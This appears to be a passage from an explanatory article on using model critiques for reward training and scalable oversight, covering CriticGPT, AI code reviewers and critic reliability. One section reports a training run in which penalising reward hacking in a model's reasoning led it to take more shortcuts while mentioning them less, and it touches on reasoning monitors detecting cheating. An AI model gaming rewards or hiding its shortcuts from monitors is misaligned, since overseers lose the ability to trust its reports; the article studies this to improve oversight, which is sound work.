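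The researchers then gave a reward model extra credit when its main criticisms matched a human critic's, but only if its verdict was also right. Its critiques became more varied and more direct, with words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" in place of "clear" and "comprehensive". Its verdicts improved modestly, with average accuracy of 61.6 per cent without human critiques and 63.4 per cent with them. The second figure is the average of the seven individual scores, although the paper reports it as 64.8 per cent. When the researchers used each reward model to train a chatbot, other models preferred the chatbot based on human critiques 52 per cent of the time and the other chatbot 39 per cent.

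Human critiques were useful partly as a reference for judging other critiques. On a small set of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini recognised whether a critique was sound 49 per cent of the time when it judged the critique directly, and 86 per cent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human critic's.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of the detail in human critiques. They had 12,000 of these critiques for a collection of 60,000 preference pairs. A language model turned each critique into a list of key points, and another model learned to write similar lists for the remaining pairs. A checker then recorded whether a generated critique matched each key point, missed it or got it wrong. With *m* matched, *u* missed and *e* wrong, the critique's score is:

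2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67. The formula therefore rewards accuracy and coverage, and penalizes a false statement about a key point more than an omission. However, it doesn't count anything the critique adds beyond the listed points. A model could raise needless objections to every sentence without lowering its score, so this reward does little to discourage critiques that work through a standard checklist.

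On seven benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 3.3 points for one model and 2.9 for another, compared with rewarding only the verdict. In tests on the second model, the reward for matching key points reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.8 to 17.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also applied Wang and colleagues' method to the same two models, and average accuracy rose by 0.3 points for one and fell by 0.2 for the other. Human critiques don't always help, and reducing one to a single similarity score may discard much of what makes it useful.

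Training with the better reward model also produced a better assistant. Li and colleagues trained a small assistant for 100 steps with each of several reward models. On a test of following precise instructions, the assistant scored 84.8 per cent before training, 83.7 per cent after training with the verdict-only reward model and 87.1 per cent after training with theirs.

### One criterion at a time

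Another way to make a rating more specific is to use a rubric, a list of criteria such as plot and character, and judge each criterion separately. The separate ratings show what kind of fault a text has but not which passage contains it. They may be the best option when the fault has no single location, as with a story whose characters never develop.

A fixed rubric with one overall score has many of the problems of an ordinary rating. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction using such a score as the reward. The rewards kept rising, but the stories soon stopped improving relative to the untrained model's. Some also became repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

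The researchers then had an unaltered copy of Qwen3-4B compare the model's stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time, instead of giving absolute scores. They also started training with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion received half of the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent when the model was trained with the fixed rubric. Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs, which achieved 69.6 per cent without the gradual introduction of criteria.

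Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. They didn't compare the trained model's stories with the fixed-rubric model's, so the evidence for an advantage over that method comes from judgments by other models.

On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the new method improved the score by 14.6 per cent and the fixed rubric by 8.3 per cent. Most of the benefit here came from introducing criteria gradually. Comparing answers in pairs added little, which Motwani and colleagues suggest is because a judge can score a criterion such as listing a treatment's side effects fairly reliably without a comparison.

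The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The stories improved on the trained criterion throughout, but their overall quality rose only until about step 100 and then declined, even though the feedback was as specific as before.

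## Using model critiques to help people supervise models

Motwani and colleagues could spot the decline in their stories because they also judged each one as a whole. Any model's outputs need this kind of checking, which gets harder as they become longer and more specialised. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge outputs they would struggle to judge alone. In one such method, a second model comments on the output before a person judges it.

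Usually, the critic quotes a passage and describes what is wrong with it. A person checks each comment, discards the bad ones and uses the rest to score the output or have it corrected. With Teo's paragraph, the person would keep the comment about the year and delete the one about the wind-up watch. This check makes the feedback more accurate, but its coverage, the last of the four tests of faithful feedback, still depends largely on what the critic mentioned.

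### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that comments on code. Saunders and colleagues had already shown that critiques help labellers find flaws in summaries. The new study used harder material, mostly Python code that ChatGPT had written in response to realistic requests.

Training a critic is hard when nobody knows which faults a program contains. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the critiques should have found. The researchers used these rankings for preference training with a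 reward model. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests. The researchers suspect this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more bugs than the human reviewers did. On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred model critiques 63 per cent of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the models. They think these reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries.

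Both sets of bugs are biased tests. The inserted bugs resembled most of CriticGPT's training data, which favours the model. A person had already spotted each of the natural bugs, so that set excludes bugs that people tend to miss.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of:

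reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising λ to 0.3 changes the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, which puts the longer critique first. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a model, and they said the rate of invented bugs was still quite high.

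Contractors also received CriticGPT's comments as a starting point for their own critiques. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT's, but more than people's. For a given level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model could alone at any setting of λ. People therefore seem to have contributed mostly by filtering the comments.

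CriticGPT also found problems in non-code training data. It reviewed answers that one person had rated "flawless", and when it reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so comparing the two figures overstates its advantage. If it criticised fewer than a quarter of all the answers, it would have exposed problems in less than 6 per cent of the total, though its critiques would still have shown people which answers to recheck.

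The researchers didn't test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

### Critics in everyday use

Several companies now offer critics that review real code. When a developer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, the critic comments on particular lines. The developer can then change the code, reply or ignore the comment, which gives researchers a record of how people handle each comment.

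Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI uses on all its own pull requests. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 from outside the company each day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code. Its developers chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. They wanted each comment to have a high value of:

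P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the benefit of catching the problem, V is the effort of checking the comment, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being right. If the problem is a typo and catching it would save only 2 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

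Authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. Other studies have reported very different rates. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI reviewers with human ones in 300 open-source projects. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports a one-week trial of a security reviewer on two production lines. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a figure for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against written guidelines. *SWR-Bench* (2025) measured precision, the share of comments that identified a known problem, on a benchmark of real pull requests.

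| Reviewer | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *iCodeReviewer*, one production line | Comments accepted | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments resolved | About 40% |
| CodeRabbit | Comments accepted, among those with a reply | 36.4% |
| 16 AI reviewers | Suggested code adopted | 16.6% |
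| A reviewer based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Comments matching a known problem | 9.85% |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. At a precision of 9.85 per cent, even comments about the hour-long bug would waste more time than they saved. But the true precision may be higher, because a benchmark like this can count a valid comment as a false alarm if nobody had recorded the problem. The model is also old.

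The CodeRabbit figure covers only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, about 9 per cent of those Lin and colleagues collected. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and to make the change without replying when they agree. Of the comments with replies, developers rejected 56.3 per cent and discussed another 7.3 per cent. They rejected 35.8 per cent of comments about the code's function for being invalid, meaning wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. For comments about how easy the code would be to maintain, a clash with the project's own practices was a more common reason, so developers can reject a comment even when it is accurate.

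In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 56.5 per cent of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6 per cent of those from AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. They didn't adopt the other 73,000 or more AI suggestions. The code also grew more in size and complexity after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones.

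A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the comments were right. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* points out that a code change after a comment is only a recorded response. A tired author might accept a mistaken comment just to finish the review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research on developers who trust AI suggestions too much, become less vigilant or approve changes with little scrutiny. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

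### People write the critique and a model revises

People can also write the critiques instead of models. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* to produce detailed descriptions of about 4,000 video clips. A full description is 200–400 words long and tiring for a person to write. Models write fluently but invent objects, confuse left with right, or describe a moving camera as still.

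Trained annotators first labelled features that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake and changes of focus. A model used the labels to draft a description. The annotator then wrote a critique that explained what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model produced a new description. If the new description still contained mistakes, the annotator revised the critique and the model wrote another description.

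In a user study, this method was more efficient than having people edit the draft by hand, and it produced more accurate and better-written descriptions. Cen and colleagues think that people check details better when they don't also have to compose sentences. The result suggests that a person's local edits aren't always the best way to correct a model's draft. But these descriptions are supposed to leave out personal impressions, so it doesn't matter if the model's wording replaces the annotator's, though it would in Teo's paragraph.

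For each completed description, the researchers had a draft, a critique and a corrected version. They used these to train an open model, Qwen3-VL, to write, judge and critique descriptions. The resulting model outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training on the critiques and on preferences between drafts and corrected versions worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on good descriptions.

Cen and colleagues also tested how three aspects of critique quality affected training. The invented examples below illustrate them. Suppose a draft says the camera is still and the subject waves with the right hand, when in fact the camera shakes slightly and the subject waves with the left.

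| Property | A critique that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (precision) | "The camera shakes slightly, the subject waves with the left hand, and there is a dog." There is no dog. |
| Completeness (recall) | "The subject waves with the left hand." It doesn't mention the camera. |
| Constructiveness | "The hand and the camera movement are both wrong." It doesn't say what to write instead. |

All three properties affected how well the trained models performed. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that models fixed more faults when the feedback also said how to fix them. It also suggests that developers shouldn't select critiques for accuracy alone, since a critic can avoid false alarms by saying very little.

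### A weaker critic for a stronger writer

If a critic had to be as capable as the model it checks, people would always need a second model that they might have no more reason to trust than the first. In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weaker critic could be enough by using models of different strengths to write a program, give feedback on it and revise it.

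Feedback from weaker models was sometimes as effective as feedback from stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently improved results on two sets of programming problems, APPS and DS-1000. On a third, MBPP, this mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program. MBPP's exercises are fairly simple, so the stronger models' programs probably had few mistakes.

Pan and colleagues' result is encouraging for oversight and agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a small critic trained to help a particular reviser can be more useful than a much larger critic. An OpenAI study described in *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for attempts to cheat on programming tasks. But Pan and colleagues' result holds only in some cases, and feedback that helps a model revise a program may be less useful to a person deciding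 whether to trust the program.

### Faults that nobody mentions

A person who checks a critic's comments can easily remove a false one, but a fault the critic missed gives them nothing to check. Suppose the critic raises a share *c* of the real faults, the person keeps a share *k* of those comments, and the person independently finds a share *h* of the faults the critic missed. Together they find:

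ck + (1 − c)h

With *c* = 0.6, *k* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.3, the person finds 66 per cent of the faults. If they rely on the comments and stop reading the rest carefully, *h* might fall to 0.05, and they would find 56 per cent. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT seldom added comments, which suggests that *h* can be low in practice.

A second model may not notice what a text leaves out. In word-list tests by Chen and colleagues, models seldom noticed missing items. Models also sometimes object to correct lists, so the researchers subtracted the rate of these false alarms from the detection rates. The result was 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and only 9 for omissions. The margin of error for omissions includes zero, so the models may have had no real ability to notice them.

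The same pattern appeared in a large system that used model-written answer keys. Among 43,227 scored items, errors in the keys were about ten times as likely to be missing answers as wrong ones. Models judged these errors, so the ratio is less certain than the results with planted faults. Chen and colleagues warn that a review process that only removes entries will push an answer key further towards omission. A person who deletes a critic's comments without adding any has the same effect on a critique.

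Critics whose comments are mostly good also miss problems. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which describes a test called CR-bench, reports that 84 per cent of AI reviewers' comments were useful, but four reviewers together passed only 41.5 per cent of the tests. It attributes the low figure to what the reviewers look at rather than to an inability to find real problems. Someone who checked only the comments would have thought very highly of the reviewers.

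Some faults are spread over a whole text. For example, an essay might use "freedom" to mean freedom from government in its premises and freedom from poverty in its conclusion. Each sentence could be defensible even though the argument fails. A critic that attaches every comment to a quotation can report this fault, but it has to notice the connection and choose which passage to quote. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and they didn't test such cases. A person who checks one quotation at a time has the same difficulty, much like Sommers's students, who attended to single words.

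### Mistakes the critic shares with the writer

A critic is most likely to miss a fault if it has the same misconception as the writer. Suppose a text has 100 faults and the critic misses 40 of them, 10 by chance and 30 because it shares the writer's misconception. Running the same critic again might catch some of the 10, but it would keep missing the other 30. A critic with different misconceptions might catch some of those 30.

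In practice, models often check their own work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code that an agent had written, and in 94 per cent of them the same agent did both. These reviews led to code changes 30.9 per cent of the time, compared with 24.5 per cent when agents reviewed human code. The comments may have been more useful, or an agent may tend to accept its own criticism. The rate of code changes doesn't measure how many faults both the writer and the reviewer missed.

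OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent, Codex, also use the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36 per cent of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46 per cent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues took this to mean that the reviewer remained similarly effective. In another test, however, it found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its results on Codex's code fell more sharply when it had less time to reason.

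Shared misconceptions could explain that difference. But Codex may also make subtler mistakes than people do, which would be harder for any reviewer to find. The test included only problems that people had already identified, so it can't show how many problems both the people and the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to directly measure whether a model is learning to avoid its own checks.

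### When training rewards a clean review

A critic's comments become less reliable as evidence if developers use them to train the writer. A writer can receive fewer comments by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the critic doesn't notice. Suppose a critic checks dates but ignores vague phrases. A model could avoid criticism of Teo's paragraph by changing "July 1968" to "one summer in the sixties". This would remove the error, but the model would have learned to avoid precise dates and might still be wrong about when the landing took place.

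*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. Developers sometimes penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that the model writes before an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

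During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better.

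In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, since models can also learn shortcuts in ordinary training. The accident happened in a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

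The penalty in this case applied to the model's reasoning, while most critiques concern its finished output. If a critic can see the whole output and the feedback corrects a real fault, the model has less opportunity to hide anything. The risk of hiding is greater when the critic sees only a part, such as a summary of a long task, and the reward depends on that part appearing free of faults. Comments that quote specific passages could make the problem worse, because they show the model which wording attracts a penalty.

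Trębacz and colleagues recommend using different reviewers for training and for helping people. A reviewer used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while one that people use should make fewer but more reliable comments. They also worry that a model trained too hard to satisfy a reviewer could become overly cautious or write in a stylised way. With separate reviewers, a habit that the training reviewer accepts is more likely to be noticed later, but only if the two have different weaknesses.

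### Checks that don't depend on the comments

Judging the output without relying on the critic's comments would partly address several of these problems. A person could read the whole text and write down its main weaknesses before seeing any comments. This would take longer, but it would protect the person's own ability to find faults, the *h* in the earlier formula. Cen and colleagues' annotators did something similar when they labelled the important features of a video before the model described it, so they had a list to compare the description with.

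Whole-text checks also have weaknesses. When Kaliutau asked models whether a rewritten passage kept its meaning, the models often approved serious changes unless they had a checklist. A check for completeness therefore works better if someone first lists what the text should contain. For code, developers can also run the finished program against tests that the critic didn't write.

Independent critics help catch mistakes that one critic shares with the writer. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught more planted errors in research papers than the best one did alone. But each additional critic also adds false alarms, and models from different companies may still share misconceptions if they learned from much the same text. A weaker critic of a different kind could be more useful than another copy of the strongest model, if it is good enough at the task.

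People can estimate how often all the critics miss a fault by checking a random sample of the passages that no critic commented on. Suppose a person carefully reads 150 of these passages and finds no faults. If 2 per cent of all uncommented passages contained a fault, the chance of this result would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 2 per cent, but only for faults that this person can recognise within a passage. Checking for faults spread over a whole argument would require a sample of complete texts.

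Developers can also test the critic and the people who use it. They could insert known faults, as McAleese and colleagues did, and see whether the critic reports them and whether people notice the ones it misses. They could also insert false comments to see whether people approve everything. Chen and colleagues used a related method on model-written tests for programs, discarding any set of tests that rejected a solution known to be correct. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most 5 per cent of correct solutions, down from 58–92 per cent, but only 5–39 per cent of the sets passed this check. Correcting the expected results in the discarded sets, by running a program known to work, produced three to eleven times as many usable sets.

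Such a method needs at least one answer known to be right, which is easy to get for a small program and harder for an essay. An editor could still give a critic a passage that several good readers admire and see how much of it the critic flags. If the critic flagged the glare and the soup in Teo's paragraph, the editor would have reason to distrust its other comments on style, even if it was right about the moon landing.
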